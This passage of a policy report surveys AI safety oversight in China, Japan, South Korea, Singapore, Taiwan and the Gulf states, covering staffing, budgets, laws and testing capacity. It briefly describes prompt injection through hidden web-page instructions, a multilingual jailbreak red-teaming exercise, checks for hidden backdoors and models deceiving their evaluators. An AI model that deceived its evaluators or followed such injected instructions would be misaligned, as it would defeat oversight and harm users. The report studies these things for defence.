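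Chinese law so far does little to help institutions judge frontier risks or act on them. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models' risks and to track where the models go. They propose a permanent assessment centre that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators. It would sort models by capability and by how easily they could spread, with the strictest treatment for those that could cause serious harm if misused. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

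Developers can reduce the danger by releasing a model in stages, for example by offering it through their own servers first and publishing the weights only after further tests. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, the successor to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in September 2026. The staged release is evidence of competent state oversight only if officials required the delay or could have extended it, since a company may also stage a release for commercial reasons, such as earning money from the model before giving it away. The newsletter's October issues reported other steps by developers, including a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

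Export controls give the state another way to intervene, including in foreign releases that the filing process doesn't cover. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter controls on advanced models, after meetings with companies about restricting overseas access to the most capable ones. But in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard laboratory heads say they were under no pressure to stop publishing weights. By late October China had new AI export controls, but AI Safety in China judged that they were "not the end of open weight".

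Controls like these show that Beijing can restrict a model, but not that it can judge how dangerous one is. Arcesati notes that the plans may have come from worry about leaking technology and know-how, which has little to do with whether a model is safe. Officials protecting a national advantage would look at how far ahead a model is, but preventing a biological attack requires assessing what a hostile user in China or abroad could do with it.

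### How quickly could advice become binding?

The strongest evidence that Chinese institutions can act quickly comes from cybersecurity. When OpenClaw spread rapidly through China in early 2026, several agencies responded within about two months. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. The national computer emergency centre described specific attacks in mid-March, including instructions hidden in web pages, and the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual for the general public a week later. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program. The agencies' warnings reached a very large audience.

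OpenClaw was an easy case in some respects. Independent foreign developers had created it, so no Chinese official had to admit a mistake, and cybersecurity staff already understood flaws of that kind. The agencies also mostly issued advice. But the case shows that agencies with overlapping responsibilities can act without blocking each other when they agree on the danger.

China has also started connecting its evaluators with the people who write its standards. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety and made Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory its chair. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the computer emergency centre, a police research institute and the state's information security evaluation centre. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". If the group wrote a standard for dangerous capabilities and the CAC added it to the filing process,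 people who understand the tests would have helped set the conditions for launching a model.

The group's more modest priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, data security and the grading of applications, but no separate standard for biological weapons or loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The CAC has since flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks, so opinion may be changing. For now, China relies on developers for much of its frontier safety work. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar cited in ChinAI, explains that the rules do not require regular attempts to break frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and developers' timely reports to the government.

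Growth goals also give officials reasons to delay acting on risks. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability, and blocking a model can hurt the first three. They also describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, so the government would lose money and prestige if it held back one of the company's models. Moonshot launched its powerful Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference where Xi spoke about safety. An evaluator who found a serious fault that week would have had to ask to postpone a national showcase.

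National leaders are also sending mixed signals. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes two from September 2026 in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". Later that month, according to the White House, Beijing agreed to regular talks on AI and a communication channel for incidents. A government can reject a slowdown and still want better tests, but rejecting one makes it harder for an official to argue for delaying a particular model.

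Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing is increasingly willing to slow model releases. After Xi's speech, she expected more capability testing before launch. In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was less sure that Beijing would act on its words, and noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

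Schaefer is probably right about cyberattacks. The security ministries care about them, Chinese institutes can already test for some of the relevant skills, and the filing process provides a way to enforce the results. Binding rules on loss of control will probably take longer, because experts disagree about how to measure it and no ministry is clearly responsible for it. Progress would likely appear in revisions to TC260's January 2025 plan for AI safety standards. If a revised plan includes mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds and a named evaluator, the Shanghai laboratory's findings could start to affect which models reach the public.

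## Who staffs AI oversight in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan?

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan have small AI evaluation bodies that depend heavily on research institutes and cannot stop a release. None of the four governments has anything like China's compulsory filing for public chatbots, so evaluators who want to test a new model before launch usually have to ask the developer. Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had the three highest scores in Evans and Rauch's survey of economic bureaucracies, and post-war Japan was the original model of a developmental state. That these states do not have some of the world's best-staffed AI evaluators suggests that bureaucratic skill does not transfer to every new task.

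| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation body | AI Safety Institute (February 2024) | AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | AI Safety Institute (2024) | AI evaluation centre (December 2023) |
| Host | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | ETRI, a state electronics laboratory | Nanyang Technological University | Digital ministry |
| Headcount | About 30, including part-timers (March 2026) | 8 at opening, about 30 planned; no confirmed current figure | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure |
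| Technical share | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure |
| Budget | ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million) in extra funds for fiscal 2025 | No confirmed figure; the director expected a sharp rise in 2026 | No confirmed figure; the host centre received S$50 million in 2022 | No confirmed figure |
| Secondees | From ministries and companies | From other institutes at opening | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure |
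| Access to frontier models | Cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | No guaranteed access before release | No guaranteed access known | No guaranteed access known |
| Power over a release | None | None; the science ministry can order corrections | None | None known |

### Japan's borrowed staff

Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part in the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its secretariat sits inside the IPA, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) calls the institute a "virtual organization" whose many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

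In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) reported in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) that the country's AI Safety Institute (AISI) could not yet build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. NEC and other contractors had built the testing tool it released, and the National Institute of Informatics had made the dataset it gave to foreign partners. The institute did not check models for hidden backdoors or deliberate manipulation. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, which had left the institute producing only guides for companies.

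In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to expand the Japan AI Safety Institute, aiming for 200 people, the size of the British institute. The institute had 35 staff that month, 20 of them full-time, according to its *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025). The following April the Cabinet Office counted 31, including people who also held other posts. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the order had not yet produced much growth. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute would reach 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

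The institute's funding grew faster than its staff. It got ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025, more than twenty times the ¥380 million it had received in the previous year's supplementary budget. Even 60 people costing ¥20 million each would use only ¥1.2 billion a year, so much of the rest can go to outside organisations. Under the economy ministry's plan for part of the work, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026), companies would build datasets, benchmarks and tools for testing AI agents.

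In April the Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to send 13 officials to join the institute's staff for one or two years each. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare and robotics. Three would handle AI security and national security, three administration, one international work and one surveys of AI use. The 13 would make up about a fifth of a staff of 60, and the institute was recruiting researchers and engineers separately.

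Japanese ministries commonly move generalist officials to a new post every two or three years. The institute's secretary general, Suguru Nishimura, previously worked at the communications ministry, the consulate in Sydney and a Cabinet Office team on medical data. These jobs are good preparation for coordinating twelve ministries, but they don't teach officials how to break a model's safeguards, and short postings give them little reason to learn. The regulator that oversaw Fukushima similarly lacked expertise.

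The institute's technical leaders have more relevant experience but also hold positions elsewhere. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is a former IBM AI researcher who works at the institute part-time and is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. Satoshi Sekine, a deputy director, also belongs to the National Institute of Informatics.

Companies lend staff too, on terms that leave room for conflicts of interest. The IPA pays its standard salary to the secondee's employer. Full-time secondees spend a day each month back at their company, where they report on their work and ask what the company needs. The employer can bid for the institute's contracts, except on projects its secondee takes part in. These terms keep the institute close to industry, but a secondee may hesitate to criticise a product their employer sells or uses.

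The Japan AI Safety Institute also reports that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make it harder to hire scarce AI specialists. In December 2025, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked that the institute be allowed to pay experts more than civil servants and that every ministry send it a secondee.

Japan's AI promotion law, in full effect since September 2025, gives the institute little power over developers. The law lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance, but it sets no penalties. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes that the institute is not a regulator and does not issue fines or approvals.

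Japan relies on diplomacy for access to foreign models. Its AI safety institute signed memoranda with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The main points of the Anthropic agreement are sharing information, developing tests and exchanging views on where AI is heading. They do not include a right to test models before release. By June 2026 the government was revising its six-month-old AI plan to account for the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In November, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that Japan would ask American AI firms for early warning of software flaws.

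### South Korea's ministry funds models and polices them

South Korea put its AI safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which had helped create the country's telecommunications industry. The safety institute started with eight ETRI staff and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. It still hires through ETRI, as Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* shows.

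A laboratory can recruit more freely than a ministry. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reports that in June 2024, after the government relaxed its rules for public research institutes, ETRI's president suggested that Ha Jung-woo might become the institute's first director. Ha ran AI research at the internet company Naver. The post went to Kim Myung-joo, a professor, and Ha became the South Korean president's senior secretary for AI in 2025. His career is only one example, but promoting AI can give an engineer more influence than testing it.

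In a November 2026 interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), Kim described the institute's first two years of work. It had tested the models in the government's national foundation model project and had taken part in checks at the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI systems into use. Kim said the institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. The institute itself neither permits nor stops releases. The main gap was access to unreleased models, because developers do not always invite the institute to test the products it wants to examine.

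The national project solves the institute's access problem only for the models the state funds. Teams that want public money and computing power have good reason to accept a safety test, just as Korean shipbuilders once accepted export targets in return for cheap loans. But Korean grants give officials no leverage over American or Chinese developers, whose models are generally more capable.

The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives legal powers to the science ministry. The OECD notes that the act provides for the safety institute and also supports the industry through research, data infrastructure and AI clusters. Its special safety duties apply only to very large models, and the decree that accompanied the act put the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A common estimate of training compute is

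operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers it learns) on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations if the model uses every parameter for each token. That is less than a third of the threshold, so a very large Korean model could fall outside the duties even though it might be able to help with a cyberattack.

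Developers above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling incidents and report to the ministry. The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), less than the price of many advanced AI chips. When the act took effect, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

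The same ministry is in charge of building up Korean AI. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) put the country's AI budget for 2026 at 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion), nearly three times the previous year's, and reported that the ministry planned to speed up work on foundation models and obtain 260,000 advanced chips. The institute also expected sharply more money, and Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that this would expand its testing. ETRI, which hosts the institute, has a small dual mandate of its own because it also trains AI models.

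### Singapore's university institute and testing tools

Singapore's government chose an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. In 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation committed S$50 million to the centre for research on privacy, data sharing and digital identity, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. That money was for the host centre, so it is a poor guide to what the institute spends on AI safety. The centre lists testing, safe model design, content assurance and governance as the institute's initial interests.

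Singapore sets ministers' salaries by reference to the incomes of its 1,000 highest-earning citizens, and its senior officials also earn far more than their counterparts in most countries. But university researchers are not on the civil service pay scale, so high official pay probably does more to raise the quality of the officials who read the institute's findings than of the researchers who produce them. That is still useful, because a capable official is more likely to notice when an evaluation has missed something.

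The officials most likely to use the findings work at IMDA, which both regulates the technology and media sectors and promotes their growth, as Singapore AISI explains. IMDA's best-known contribution to AI oversight is AI Verify, a testing framework and set of software tools that IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes alongside the institute. A company uses the tools on its own system. It answers questions about how it manages the system, runs technical tests of properties such as fairness and robustness, and receives a report it can show to customers.

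Singapore first designed AI Verify for conventional systems, such as one that scores loan applications, and later added a separate tool, Moonshot, for language models. Both make testing cheaper, especially for a bank or hospital without its own AI laboratory. But AI Verify sets no pass mark, and companies choose which systems to test. A developer with a dangerous model could skip the test or keep the result private.

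### Taiwan's law and evaluation centre

Taiwan's digital ministry opened its evaluation centre before any of the other three governments had a safety institute. The centre offers voluntary tests of AI products, including language models, for qualities such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and security. In December 2025 Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act that sets out principles and makes the National Science and Technology Council the lead authority. The act leaves the digital ministry to develop a way of classifying risks and sets no fines for developers.

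The council also funds TAIDE, a project to build a Taiwanese language model, so Taiwan's lead authority both oversees and promotes AI. The National Security Bureau has done some of the more pointed testing. In November 2025 it published an examination of five Chinese chatbots and warned that they collected too much personal data and gave answers that favoured Beijing. Taiwanese officials had strong reasons to publish those faults, so a better test of their independence would be whether they published a serious fault in a model their own government had funded.

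### What can these institutes test?

The institutes have demonstrated their abilities most clearly in joint exercises run by a ten-member international network that includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Mandarin. The detailed report came out in June 2025.

1. The teams translated questions on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, as well as "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts in total.
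2. Each team put the prompts to both models in its own language.
3. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who spoke the language judged the answers too.
4. The teams compared the results across languages and looked for disagreements between the AI judge and the human ones.

The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so an institute relying on it alone could have misjudged a model's safety in some languages. A developer in California might easily overlook both problems. In his 2026 interview, Kim likewise said that a model's safety results can differ between English and Korean, and that foreign scores therefore do not settle whether a model is safe in South Korea.

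If the teams divided the exercise's 6,000 prompts evenly, each language had about 120 for each type of harm. With a true failure rate of 10%, the margin of error for that sample is about 5 percentage points. The test could therefore reveal a badly protected language, but it could not reliably rank two with failure rates of 8% and 12%. It covered harmful content more than dangerous abilities. The teams needed no developer's permission to test open-weight models.

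The third exercise moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain's institute led on cyberattacks. That division suggests the Asian institutes were stronger on language and everyday risks than on the abilities that most worry evaluators of frontier models.

According to 春夏冬, Japan's institute has since tested one of those abilities itself, scoring models out of 16 on how well they could develop attack code. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute called GLM-5.2's ability "limited". This complements the American finding that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help with cyberattacks, because a model that doesn't refuse such requests may still not be very good at them.

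As in China's filing test, though, an average can hide a serious failure. A model that completed one attack in ten and failed the others entirely would average only 1.6 points, but an attacker could try again. The test is still progress for an institute that the Cabinet Office had described a few months earlier as unable to evaluate models itself.

### Do strong bureaucracies hire evaluators or borrow them?

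These governments mostly borrow staff from other institutions. South Korea staffed its institute from a state laboratory, Singapore used a university centre, and Japan combines secondees and part-timers with the work of its national research institutes. Kim would go further and have specialist companies carry out many of the tests. He argues that one institute can't do everything, since judging whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different skills from judging whether it is addictive to teenagers.

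Developmental states have long relied on research institutes in this way. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute trained engineers and spun off the chipmaker TSMC, and ETRI developed mobile phone technology with Korean manufacturers. Ministries set the direction and controlled the money, while engineers worked in laboratories with looser rules on pay and hiring. Officials could tell from sales whether a project had worked, but they have to understand a report on a model's ability to deceive its evaluators.

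Borrowing expertise therefore leaves a gap between expertise and authority. In South Korea, the evaluators work at ETRI, while the ministry has the power to order corrections. Japan's evaluators can advise the government, but the government has little power to act on their advice. A strong general bureaucracy could still narrow the gap by hiring a few technical officials in the ministries that receive the evaluators' reports. Japan's current secondment plan mostly moves people from ministries into the institute, although officials who return after two years may bring back some knowledge.

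Japan offers reasonable support for the prediction that staffing matters more than regime type. The Cabinet Office attributed the institute's lack of technical evaluation to a shortage of staff and money, and the institute tested attack skills after its funding rose. But this is only one case, and contractors and partner institutes were also involved, so it is hard to tell how much the institute's own staff contributed. Nobody can test the prediction properly in South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan without knowing how many evaluators they employ.

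### Does the dual mandate show?

In a presentation in *JAI-Trust*, the Japanese institute's director, 村上 (2026), describes its purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (経済産業省) expects better guides and tests to increase private investment in AI. Good safety tests may well do so by giving hospitals and factories the confidence to buy AI products. But a test that delays an important product reduces investment, at least for a while.

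South Korea's compute threshold exempts most domestic developers, its grace period delays the first fines until at least 2027, and its maximum fine would have little effect on a large company. These terms are consistent with a ministry that does not want to slow the firms it funds. A cautious regulator might also choose them for a new law, since companies need time to learn the rules and a high threshold concentrates attention on the most capable models. Legislators agreed to the small fines, so the ministry was not solely responsible for the law's weakness.

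The ministry can be strict with large companies when industrial goals are at stake. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's cloud company from the national model project, mainly because its model used a component from a Chinese model and so was not original enough. Amsden admired this kind of discipline in South Korea's industrial policy. The ministry is not known to have held back a national model because of a safety finding. If it did so after the grace period ends, that would be good evidence against the dual-mandate theory.

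Officials also seem to know more about what firms are building than about how their systems fail, as the theory would predict. The South Korean ministry can follow its national models through regular competitions. But in November 2026 Kim was still asking for procedures to obtain the activity logs of AI systems after accidents, including those abroad that affect Koreans. The institute planned to open a public portal for reporting harm in early 2027 and had recruited 80 volunteers to look for errors. Those reports would not have to go through a developer or a ministry first.

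### The case for specializing in tests and standards

This approach is defensible because the four governments have few frontier developers to oversee, and repeating the same biological weapons tests in Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore and Taipei would waste the time of scarce experts. The governments can contribute more by finding failures in Asian languages, writing standards and making tests cheap enough for ordinary companies. ETRI led more than five years of work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard for testing AI systems. Japan has eight groups developing benchmarks on subjects including jailbreaks, leaks and AI agents. If other countries recognised the results, as Kim hopes, a developer could have a system tested once instead of four times.

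The defence is strongest for Singapore, which built its tools early and led joint exercises. It is weaker for Japan, because the Cabinet Office attributes the focus on guides to a shortage of money and staff, and the government now wants the institute to evaluate the misuse of frontier models. South Korea has less reason to leave dangerous capabilities to others, because it is paying companies to build more powerful domestic models.

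Specialization also depends on others doing the remaining work and sharing the results. American and British evaluators may find that a new model can attack a power grid, but they can classify the finding, and the developer can refuse to share it. Even if the full report reaches Seoul or Taipei, someone there has to be able to judge it, and people who have only written standards may struggle to do so.

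A small team that tests dangerous capabilities would reduce this dependence without copying the whole British institute. It could start with open-weight models, as Japan has done, because it can test these without the developer's agreement and they include many of China's most capable systems. Ten evaluators sharing tests with their counterparts in the other three countries could do much of this work, and they would know much better what to ask for when a foreign developer offered access to a closed model.

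## Who staffs AI oversight in the Gulf states?

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have far more money for AI than most governments, and their rulers can create an agency by decree. So far they have used this money and power mainly to build and adopt AI. None of the three has a public body known to test frontier models before release, and no Gulf state was a founding member of the international network through which Japan, South Korea and Singapore share tests.

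Gulf developers train some of their own models, including the UAE's Falcon and K2 families and Saudi Arabia's Arabic model, ALLaM, but these are less capable than frontier models. The region's data centres matter more. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, so a Gulf regulator may eventually have to oversee a frontier model that a foreign company trains on its territory.

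### Saudi Arabia's AI authority

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), founded in 2019, promotes, operates and regulates AI. Its mandate covers regulation, development, oversight and coordination, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. It also runs a platform that links data from more than 60 government bodies, according to the communications ministry (MCIT). An SDAIA official who found a serious fault in a government AI system might therefore be criticising a colleague's work as well as the national plan.

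SDAIA's main document on AI safety is the National AI Risk Management Framework. Gowling WLG dates it to April 2026. SDAIA announced it on 14 July, according to LexisNexis' *Saudi Arabia National AI Risk Management Framework Launched* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026) gives that as the date of adoption. It applies to every public and private organisation in the country. An organisation describes its AI system, lists the risks, scores and treats each one, and keeps monitoring them. The score is

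risk level = likelihood × impact

Both factors run from 1 to 4. An event with less than a 1% chance of happening in a year scores 1 for likelihood, and a catastrophe scores 4 for impact. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.9% therefore gets a combined score of 4, which counts as medium risk, the same as a trivial fault that is almost certain to occur. This may be good enough for a hospital ranking its everyday problems, but it suits frontier models badly because a yearly chance of 0.9% adds up to about one in six over 20 years.

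The framework is a guide with no benchmarks or rules for testing models, so two companies could test the same model in very different ways and both comply. Gowling WLG mentions no penalties, though it expects the framework's accountability principles to shape later enforcement. Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and SDAIA's guideline on generative AI is not binding either.

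Stronger rules may follow from a consultation that SDAIA opened in April 2026. The proposed policy would require companies that develop, operate or deploy AI to register with SDAIA and renew a certificate every year. Large companies and high-risk sectors would have to comply first, and companies would have to submit regular safety reports on high-risk systems, including any incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). Officials would need a way to check that these reports were accurate.

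SDAIA is large, but most of its staff probably have little to do with judging models. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimated that it had about 5,600 employees, with an average tenure of 2.2 years (*How many employees work at SDAIA?*, 2025). SDAIA's training programmes have reached more than 1.5 million citizens, including 14,495 specialists, according to Riyadh Daily (2026), but most of these trainees will never work in oversight. No confirmed figures show how many SDAIA employees evaluate models, how many are foreign, or how much of the work consultants do. Saudi state bodies can publish such figures. For example, the country's sovereign wealth fund had 2,962 employees at the end of 2024, about 85% of them Saudi, according to Argaam's *Highlights of PIF's human capital* (2025).

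The same fund owns HUMAIN, an AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs. HUMAIN builds data centres, sells computing power and develops ALLaM, which began as an SDAIA project. SDAIA also reports to the crown prince, in his role as prime minister. If its staff found that ALLaM was unsafe, they would have to report this to the chairman of the company that sells it, and the fault might come from SDAIA's own earlier work.

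### The UAE and Qatar

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, in 2017. In June 2026 it put him in charge of a new Federal Authority for AI and Data, which combines his AI office, the national data office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator. According to *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026), the authority will develop AI legislation, oversee digital government services and help increase AI's contribution to the economy. Ata does not list model testing among its duties, and there is no confirmed figure for the size of its staff.

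The emirate of Abu Dhabi holds much of the UAE's power over AI, and its Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council has directed policy and research there since January 2024. The council's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. He also chairs G42 and the AI investment company MGX, and G42's chief executive was among the council's first members. These ties give the council excellent information about G42. But embedded autonomy also requires officials who can refuse a firm, and Sheikh Tahnoun would have to refuse a company he chairs.

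The overlap could help in an emergency, since a G42 engineer might be able to warn someone inside the company who has the power to stop a launch. But nobody outside the company would need to hear about the warning, and if a G42 manager suppressed it, the engineer would have no obvious other way to raise it.

G42 signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the following February it published its own framework for frontier risks, with contributions from two foreign nonprofits, METR and SaferAI. The framework focuses on biological threats and offensive hacking. G42 commits to testing models that may be approaching dangerous capability levels, and to basing its safeguards on use and its security for the model's weights on the results. An internal board of senior risk and legal staff oversees the process.

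G42's commitment is closer to frontier oversight than SDAIA's framework because it links particular capabilities to particular responses. But G42 sets the thresholds, arranges the tests and employs the people who make the decisions, and no known Emirati law requires it to keep that commitment.

Qatar has a national AI committee under its communications ministry, and its cyber security agency has issued guidelines on using AI safely. Its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Qai, in December 2025. As in the other two countries, the number of staff who evaluate models is unconfirmed.

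| Body | Leader or chair | Main work | Known role in testing frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDAIA (Saudi Arabia) | Abdullah Alghamdi | Strategy, rules, data systems and training | None |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Data centres, cloud services and models | None as an overseer |
| Federal Authority for AI and Data (UAE) | Omar Al Olama | Strategy, legislation and digital services | None |
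| AI and Advanced Technology Council (Abu Dhabi) | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed | Policy and research plans for the emirate | None |
| G42 (UAE) | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed | Data centres, cloud services and models | Tests under its own framework |

### Well-run agencies in weak bureaucracies

Organisation charts and strategy documents are poor evidence of how competent a state is, so this table does not show that Gulf states cannot oversee AI well. The region also has several pockets of effectiveness, which are public agencies that work well in states where most other agencies do not.

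Steffen Hertog, a political scientist who has studied Saudi Arabia, told Jadaliyya that the country's public sector had struggled with overstaffing and corruption since the 1950s. Yet the oil company Saudi Aramco and the petrochemicals maker SABIC had operated successfully and autonomously for decades. Hertog's *Princes, brokers and bureaucrats* attributes this unevenness to how rulers used oil money, which let them experiment with different institutions in different parts of the state. Some became networks for handing out favours, others became large, passive bureaucracies, and a few became "insulated islands of remarkable efficiency".

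Some of these well-run agencies began with foreign expertise. According to Hertog's lecture *Fiefdoms and Bureaucrats*, American advisers designed the Saudi Arabian Monetary Agency, which became one of the best central banks in the Middle East.

Hertog (2010), in *Defying the resource curse*, attributes the Gulf's profitable state companies to two conditions. The monarchies had no history of populist mobilisation, so they had fewer promises to keep about jobs and cheap goods. Their rulers also faced few constraints on economic policy, so they could protect good managers from other politicians.

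A ruler could protect an AI evaluation body in the same way, by giving it high salaries, permission to hire abroad and direct access to the palace. But rulers can tell from the accounts whether Aramco and SABIC are well run, and they have no similar measure for an evaluation body.

Isolation also limits what a capable team can achieve. Hertog found that the Saudi state could make policy quickly in some areas but failed in others, often where agencies had to coordinate with or regulate one another. AI oversight involves the same kind of work, since even an excellent team that found a fault in a HUMAIN model would need the company, its owner and probably several ministries to act.

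### What foreign experts tell rulers

Gulf governments have long hired foreign experts to make up for weak bureaucracies, and would probably staff an AI evaluation body the same way. Even a ruler who distrusts capable subordinates has little reason to fear a foreign consultant, who depends on the ruler for a contract and a visa.

*Adviser to the King* (Jones 2019) examines how this dependence affects the advice. The study draws on 19 months of fieldwork in the Gulf between 2009 and 2017, more than 65 interviews with expert advisers, and observations of advisers and rulers at palace events. Most of the evidence concerns education reform, with some on urban planning, economic policy and infrastructure.

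Advisers were often frank at first. They collected data that rulers had never seen and pointed out overstaffed ministries and poorly qualified teachers. An early McKinsey report on Bahrain's schools contained very embarrassing findings. Then the advisers learned how easily they could lose their jobs. One curriculum expert in the UAE found that an unnamed person had asked for her visa to be revoked, officially "in the public interest". Others saw rulers blame consultants for reforms the rulers had chosen.

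Few advisers lied outright, although one admitted making up some performance indicators. More often they stated a doubt once and dropped it, or buried bad news in a cheerful presentation. One expert warned an audience of rulers that no country had reformed education without a lot of time and commitment. They replied, "Excellent! Then we will be the first." Another adviser drew up a seven-year plan to reform the UAE's schools. The education minister cut it to five years, the prime minister cut it to three, and the adviser went along despite private misgivings.

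Jones argues that experts can make rulers overconfident. When a project fails, the rulers blame the team of experts and hire another. Because the rulers' institutions keep poor records, the new team often starts from the beginning. In Bahrain, PricewaterhouseCoopers replaced McKinsey and made some of the same recommendations.

Jones also ran three experiments with Kuwaiti university students to see whether experts make reforms more popular. In one, 281 women read a mock news story about a reform, and some versions mentioned help from international experts. Average support, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 without the experts and 0.63 with them. When the students then read that a similar project had failed in the UAE, the gap widened, with support at 0.72 without the experts and 0.64 with them. In another experiment, 200 women supported a traffic plan less when the experts were American (0.63)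 than when they were Kuwaiti or Chinese (0.71 for both). In the third, with 167 men, support was 0.71 if the experts had lived in Kuwait for ten years and 0.49 if they had arrived the day before.

The experiments measure what students think of experts, which is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. The interviews are more relevant to AI, but they can't show how common self-censorship is, and Jones accepts that advisers in democracies may behave in similar ways. They do suggest that a government should give foreign evaluators narrow, technical tasks, since Jones allows that experts with such tasks may do more good than those who advise rulers directly. Others can check an evaluator's report of how often a model completes a cyberattack, but a consultant who advises whether the same model can launch by a national holiday is in much the same position as the school reformer.

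### How the UAE built a nuclear regulator

The UAE has already created a safety regulator for nuclear power, a dangerous technology in which it had almost no experience. The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) oversees the Barakah plant, which a South Korean consortium built for a state company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The government publishes its nuclear policy |
| September 2009 | A new law creates FANR |
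| December 2009 | The state nuclear company selects the Korean consortium to build four reactors |
| December 2010 | The company applies for a construction licence |
| December 2011 | An IAEA team reviews the regulator for the first time |
| 2017 | The original date for the first reactor to supply power |
| 2020 | The first reactor starts |
| 2025 | All four reactors operate and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity |

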